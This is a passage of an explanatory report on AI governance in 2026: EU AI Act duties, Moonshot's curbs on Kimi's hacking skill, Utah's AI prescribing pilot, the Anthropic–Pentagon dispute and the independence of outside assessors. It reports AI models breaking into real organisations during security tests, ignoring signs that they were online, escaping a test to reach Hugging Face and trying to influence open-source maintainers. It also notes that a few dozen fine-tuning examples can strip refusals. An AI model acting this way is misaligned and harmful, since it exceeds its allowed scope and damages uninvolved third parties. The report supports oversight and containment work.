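The test is easy to apply and spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety. Training a model on the few dozen harmful examples that can sometimes undo its refusals would take far less computing power than the bank's fine-tuning. A deployer could therefore remove an important guardrail and still count as only a deployer under this test.

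The Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, meaning complete products used for certain sensitive purposes, that doesn't depend on computing power. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, modifies it substantially, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that bought a general assistant from a vendor and used it to score loan applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. This rule matters more for most deployers, because changing a system's purpose is much easier than retraining a frontier model.

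### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anyone can strip most guardrails from an open-weight model, so its developer has a reason to work on the layer that is hardest to remove, the training data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

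The guardrails on the previous model, Kimi K3, had offered little protection even when left in place. CAISI and AISI tested the model jointly, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. On average, K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

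As Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro further, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

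Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. For comparison, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

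Few developers publish a comparison with and without a guardrail, and Moonshot deserves credit for doing so. But the cuts removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the score would otherwise have gained from K3 to K3.1 Pro, or about a sixth. An attacker can still download a model that solves four out of five tasks. Hacking draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer probably can't remove much more hacking ability without making the model worse at programming.

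Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open weights help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Both points have some merit, but closed models come with classifiers and monitoring that their developers can improve, while Moonshot can't recall a downloaded copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI has called the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

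If the bank ran its assistant on Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers, almost every row of the earlier table would change. The bank would have to supply any classifiers itself, and no host or developer would be watching for misuse. It could retrain the model after a failure instead of waiting for Moonshot, if its staff knew how. CoSAI still assigns a model's built-in guardrails to the developer in this case, but Moonshot cannot keep them in place on the bank's machines. The bank would have full control but no help from the other companies, which is reasonable only for a deployer with a strong technical team.

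### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers apply to those that use high-risk systems, such as systems that score people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours and account balances would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and deployers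 must tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that score creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

These duties fit what deployers can do. The Act requires a bank to notice bad results and stop using the model, but not to examine how the model works. However, a deployer that carefully follows the provider's instructions may still harm people if those instructions are poor.

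None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

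### Utah's staged pilot of AI prescribing

Utah has tried supervising a deployer closely at first and loosening oversight as evidence comes in. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began offering an app in the state that prescribes acne treatments. The app scores a patient's acne from facial photographs, combines the score with the patient's medical history and chooses from eight creams and gels. It treats only adults with mild to moderate acne. Utah set aside its rule that only a licensed human may prescribe, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports.

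For the first 100 patients, physicians review every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the app sends prescriptions by itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, they review only a sample of at least 10%. HealthDay puts the second stage at the next 400 patients, with weekly reviews, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) puts it at 500 patients, with daily reviews.

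Nolla needs Utah's approval to move from one stage to the next. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the conditions. The app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must catch every "hard stop", a case in which the patient should not get the drug. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself when its protections for Astra were good enough.

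A hundred patients is still a small number for finding rare errors. Suppose ten of them have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, and the app catches all ten. At 95% confidence, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such cases in the long run. After 50 such cases without a miss, that figure falls to about 6%. The final stage is weaker at catching a single dangerous mistake. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one is dangerous, a 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including it.

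These odds would be alarming for heart medicine but are easier to accept for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, also says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The limit on which drugs the app can prescribe probably protects patients more than the reviews do, and Utah could set that limit without knowing anything about the model inside the app.

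Besides sampling, the state requires Nolla to report harmful events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports. A physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board oversees the prescription reviews. The board had protested that nobody consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Utah continued that pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

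Nolla remains liable if a patient is harmed. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its service and bars it from using its terms of use to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The agreement lasts twelve months and is not an endorsement.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine alone. He told the Los Angeles Times that such tools should have to meet the same high standards as humans, and that he doubted they could. The pilot may help establish whether the app meets those standards for acne creams, if Utah publishes how often the physicians disagreed with it. But Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether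 the app is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration before the pilot started.

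## When the government is the customer

A government that buys an AI model becomes a deployer, but it also makes the law, and its work includes surveillance and war. It therefore has reason to want strong guardrails on the models that criminals and foreign spies can use, and few limits on the models it uses itself. The US government acted on both interests in 2026. In March it declared Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. In June it used export controls to make the company suspend Fable 5 over a weakness in the model's guardrails.

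### Contract terms as guardrails

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic had already loosened its guardrails for this customer, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains.

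| Guardrail | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model decline some requests | Tailored to government work |
| Automatic safeguards | Detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard terms | Allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

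The two bans in the usage policy were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. A limit like this works only if the customer complies, or if the supplier learns of a breach and acts.

For about two years the government seemed content with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The only recorded problem with refusals outside the military was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the public version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

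### From contract talks to a government-wide ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two bans, one concerning surveillance and the other concerning lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target, decide that the conditions for attack are met and fire. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

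On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

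Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

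Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal, but they never reached one. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

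### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under a 2010 law on military procurement. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend that designation. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over how it obtains AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

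Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this means only covert acts, and Anthropic had insisted on its contract terms openly. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

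On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), also rejects the claim of retaliation. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

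Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading lets the defense secretary threaten any contractor that rejects his demands, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The difference between the two laws explains much of the split, but the judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. By the time of the appeals ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future updates. Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. Testing can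 miss a rare refusal, so the majority's worry is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier.

Anthropic's position has an awkward side too. If its two limits exist only in a contract, they can't disable a weapon during a battle, but they also can't prevent illegitimate surveillance. Training the limits into the model would protect the public better but give the Pentagon more reason to worry.

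On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

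At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's permanent injunction also stands, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and it protects Anthropic from the much wider ban that Trump and Hegseth announced in February.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

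President Trump set general rules for AI in national security on 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and requires the systems they use to have four properties:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps performing when circumstances change, including in conditions it was not meant for.
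- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and take corrective action.

Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in models from several vendors and avoid depending on one supplier.

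The memorandum also limits the government's own use of AI. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

Most of these requirements would suit any careful deployer. The rule against preventing use is harder to interpret. It plainly forbids a remote "kill switch", and it might also forbid a model that Anthropic had trained to refuse certain military tasks. It doesn't expressly require suppliers to permit every lawful use, though Hegseth's January order does.

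In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what that system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set those limits. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits, but questions whether people will trust this administration to apply the safeguards. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

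### What other developers accepted

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his description is weak evidence of what the safety layer does.

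Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. His January order also applies to any contract for AI services. Other developers that sell to the Pentagon have therefore probably accepted "any lawful use", with whatever technical safeguards they could negotiate. Some of their employees, at OpenAI and Google, disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting the company.

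### Who should decide on military use

The Pentagon's case for demanding all lawful uses rests on three premises:

1. Decisions about military force and intelligence belong to elected leaders and the officials who answer to them.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of those decisions away from them, because the military comes to depend on its product.
3. Commanders must know in advance that a system will work when they need it.

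Anthropic's case for keeping its limits also has three:

1. A company may choose what it sells, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.
2. The developer knows its model's weaknesses best.
3. A use may be lawful only because lawmakers have not yet considered it.

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Amodei said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. They disagree about whether a company may sell a model with limits attached, and what the government may do to a company that insists on those limits.

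The first case is a model that is unreliable at its task. A model that picks out enemy vehicles from drone footage might classify both military and civilian vehicles correctly 99% of the time. On a road with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it would mark about 10 of each as targets, so half of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. Elected leaders have the authority to accept that risk, but accepting it doesn't make the model more accurate.

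Anthropic's argument is strong here, and the Pentagon's own need for dependable weapons supports it, since a model this poor would struggle to meet the memorandum's standard of reliability. But the military also knows relevant things that the developer doesn't, such as how many civilians use the road and what would happen without an automated system. Against a salvo of missiles, a flawed defence may be much better than none. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, which would be useless in such an attack. A better contract would specify how accurate the model must be for each task and let the Pentagon use it once tests showed it met that standard.

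Lawful but contested uses raise different problems. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records, purchase records and social media posts for millions of Americans. It never had enough analysts to read them all, but a model could compile a profile of every person. Anthropic's technical knowledge matters less here, because the model might do the job very well. How much privacy people should give up is a political question, and a company has no special claim to answer it for the country.

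However, the agency's own lawyers may be the only people who have decided that the profiling is lawful, under rules written before it was possible. In that case, the principle that elected leaders should decide is a better reason to ask Congress than to let the agency go ahead. If another developer will sell the agency a similar model, Anthropic's refusal doesn't impose its view on the country, but it also does little to protect Americans from the profiling. If only one company had a good enough model, its refusal would come much closer to the "veto power" that Hegseth objected to. The government could reduce that danger by buying from several developers, without labeling any of them a threat to national security.

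## Outside assessors and trusted partners

Few customers can test a new model as thoroughly as the Pentagon, so most rely on the developer's checks or on outsiders to whom the developer has given access. Developers call many of these outsiders "partners", but the word covers two jobs. An assessor has to report what is wrong with a model or a company's safety practices, so it must be free to embarrass the developer. A trusted partner, which nobody expects to be neutral, mainly has to keep the model safe while using it to defend software.

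### What each kind of partner may see and publish

Outside assessors include evaluators who test models, auditors who check whether a company follows its own rules, and independent security researchers who look for jailbreaks. The developer usually decides whether to give them access and on what terms. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's terms for METR varied widely within a few months.

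In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, readers would never have seen it.

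Anthropic announced much better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact certain material, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

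A separate study, begun before that agreement, shows how much redactions can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, though he accepts that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, and METR could at least tell readers which findings depended on hidden evidence. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust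 its judgement on points where other experts might disagree.

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for trusted partners. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic said that checking and repairing the flaws had become harder than finding them.

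| | METR's review of the August report | METR staff inside Anthropic | Glasswing partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which also consulted the US government before expanding the programme |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors, while Anthropic provides computers and offices | Anthropic at first, then the partner |
| What it may see | One internal report | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | The model, for work on important software |
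| What it may publish | Anything Anthropic does not veto or redact | Its findings, apart from limited redactions | Partners share lessons with one another where they can, and Anthropic reports the overall results |

### The tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests ran in environments belonging to Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. As is usual in capability tests, Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines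 were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and neither company noticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its security tests on 23 July and had found the three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed either. In August, while collecting records for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic reported that it then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

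Irregular ran the test environment, so sealing it was Irregular's job. Meta, whose model broke into another company during a similar test, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), and has since cut off internet access for the models it tests. One outside expert told Semafor that this was a matter of "basic control measures", while the head of another testing firm suspected the industry needed new best practices.

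Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran or read the logs more carefully. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That seems right because, in CoSAI's terms, Anthropic was accountable for containment even though Irregular was responsible for it. Anthropic should have insisted on proof that the environment was sealed, because it had chosen to run its models without their usual guardrails and the victims had not agreed to the tests.

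The models also behaved badly. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and too willing to do harm to finish the task. One model identified its target as a real company and carried on. The companies are still just as responsible for containment, because they run such tests to find out how a model will behave.

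The same fault affected four developers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests, as The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports. OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this a "single point of failure" in how companies test frontier models. A shared testing company can use what it learns from one developer's tests to improve another's, but its mistakes also affect all the developers it tests.

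On 31 August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of containment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close supervision.
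- Tell the model which systems it must not touch.
- Monitor the test live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules would probably have prevented the July incidents. They also give the developer more say in how its assessors work. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them with the rules in place. An assessor that thought a rule made its test less realistic would have to persuade the company it was assessing to change it.

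### What independence requires

An assessor's independence depends on access as well as money. A developer that pays an assessor nothing can still influence its findings by choosing what evidence the assessor sees, or by not inviting it back. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies and would struggle to do its research without their cooperation, so it is not fully independent of them.

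Irregular is more exposed to commercial pressure, because the developers whose models it tests are its customers. It also has investors to satisfy, having raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May 2026, and Irregular told Google in late July. Google told the victims and the federal authorities but decided not to tell the public, saying the model had done no damage. It confirmed the incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Irregular had little reason to disclose the incidents first, because a testing company that publishes a customer's failures may lose customers, and Irregular would also have been publishing its own failure.

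A state assessor such as AISI doesn't depend on developers for its income, so it can publish unwelcome results without worrying about losing a contract, though it may still worry about losing access to the next model. The state also has its own interests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Public money doesn't guarantee careful testing either. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during a test in which it had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, according to EDRM (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to influence people who maintain real open-source software. AISI said that the attempts failed and that it had found no resulting harm. It disclosed this on 4 August, within weeks of the first reports about other companies' tests, whereas Google waited until a newspaper asked.

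Amazon has the most complicated position. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and earns money from hosting Claude, so it gains when Claude sells well. It also develops competing models, so it might gain if Claude looked unsafe. Its researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5's guardrails that led to the government's order. Their conflicts of interest mattered less because others could test the weakness themselves. If Amazon had reported finding no weaknesses, it would have been harder to check how thoroughly it had searched.

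Independence matters most when an assessor finds nothing wrong. A working jailbreak is good evidence whoever finds it, but the value of a clean result depends on the assessor's skill, access and willingness to report a failure. For clean results, an assessor whose income comes from the developer is a poor choice unless someone else selects it and can see its unedited findings. An investor or host is worse, because it would keep its financial interest even if someone else selected it.

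Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk. An assessor that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves, and assessors are usually much smaller than the companies they study. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts to break into its systems. In one, in March, the attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it now has staff working inside Anthropic, so a future attacker might find more.

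### Research centres or a private market

The US government has started to choose which models need special scrutiny. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency helps set the classified threshold and decides which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal by Mingyan Liu published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise to catch its errors. Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofit organisations run these centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, for the government under long-term contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

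The centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and computer security. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but thinks these resources make it manageable. Liu may be right about buildings and contracts, but the centres would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models. They would also depend on the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic, so even a centre that reported honestly on Claude could have trouble convincing Anthropic that it was neutral. Deployers would probably learn little from the results because the benchmark is classified.

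OpenAI wants private assessors to have a larger role. In its blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June 2026, it proposed that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their safety frameworks. CAISI would certify assessors and could give grants to help new ones get started. The certified assessors would also carry out periodic technical assessments of the most capable developers. A related bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license assessors.

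The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, published Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a line-by-line commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, on 18 June. Khan points out that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and that hardly any qualified auditors exist yet. She compares the plan with the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which private firms do the assessments because there are too many for officials to handle. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them itself, probably sooner and with less risk of industry influence.

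A rough calculation with invented figures supports Khan's position. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and each assessment takes six people five weeks. That comes to 900 weeks of work a year, enough for about 20 full-time staff. If the government also assessed ten times as many internal versions, it would need more than 200 additional people, and the case for private help would be stronger. Khan thinks a mixture of government and private assessors would be reasonable if the volume grows.

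Government assessment has its own drawbacks. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which also has other work to do. Khan expects skilled staff and classified computing facilities to be harder to pay for than the computing power for the tests. Most people with the right experience have worked for the companies they would assess, so CAISI would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. A single government assessor could also become a single point of failure, as Irregular did. Even so, government assessment looks better for dangerous-capability tests while there are so few developers. Private auditors seem better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, provided the company doesn't choose the auditors.

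### Who gets to be a trusted partner

Choosing trusted partners affects competition as well as security. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and rivals without access to Mythos Preview had to use weaker models. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, although criminals attack many other banks too.

In April Anthropic described its partners only broadly, as organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gave more detail on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in areas such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Estimating how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to find the most important targets, but it favours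 large suppliers over a local hospital or water company. About 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best tools.

The Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October, has much clearer rules. The lowest tier is open to individuals, who must pass an identity check and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Companies that test other organisations' defences can apply for the middle tier with evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a software flaw. To qualify without such evidence, a small firm must, among other things, be at least a year old, have two certified testers and document its recent work. Anthropic limits the middle tier to 75 users per organisation and the top tier to 25.

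The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they can't do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, but it doesn't say how the two weigh the evidence. It also considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious if its main customers are military, intelligence or police bodies. Anthropic says existing Glasswing partners moved into the top tier without new approval for current models, so the organisations with the most access got it before the new criteria existed. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

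Under Executive Order 14409, the government works with developers to select trusted partners for early access to covered frontier models, but the order gives no public criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria after consulting the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Selection would then depend on what an organisation does, not on its name or connections. Writing the criteria would take time, and some applicants would learn to meet them only on paper.

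There are good reasons to keep the threshold for dangerous hacking ability secret, since attackers could learn from it what the government fears most. There seems to be much less reason to keep a water company from knowing what security it needs to get early access. If it knew, it could fix whatever was missing, or object if a competitor with weaker security got access first.

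## How governments test models and guardrails

The United States and Britain test frontier models mainly through two government bodies, CAISI and AISI. These bodies do some of the same work as private assessors such as METR, but they can draw on their governments' classified information about weapons and hackers, and they have no product to sell. Neither body can block a release or force a developer to hand over a model.

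### The steps of a government test

A test starts with an agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, in which a developer promises the institute access to new models. With the public version, testers can do only what any customer can. To measure capability, they need a version with its guardrails reduced or removed, because if a guarded model fails to produce a working attack, they can't easily tell whether it was unable to or refused. To test the guardrails, they need the finished product with every protection switched on, and preferably details of how those protections work.

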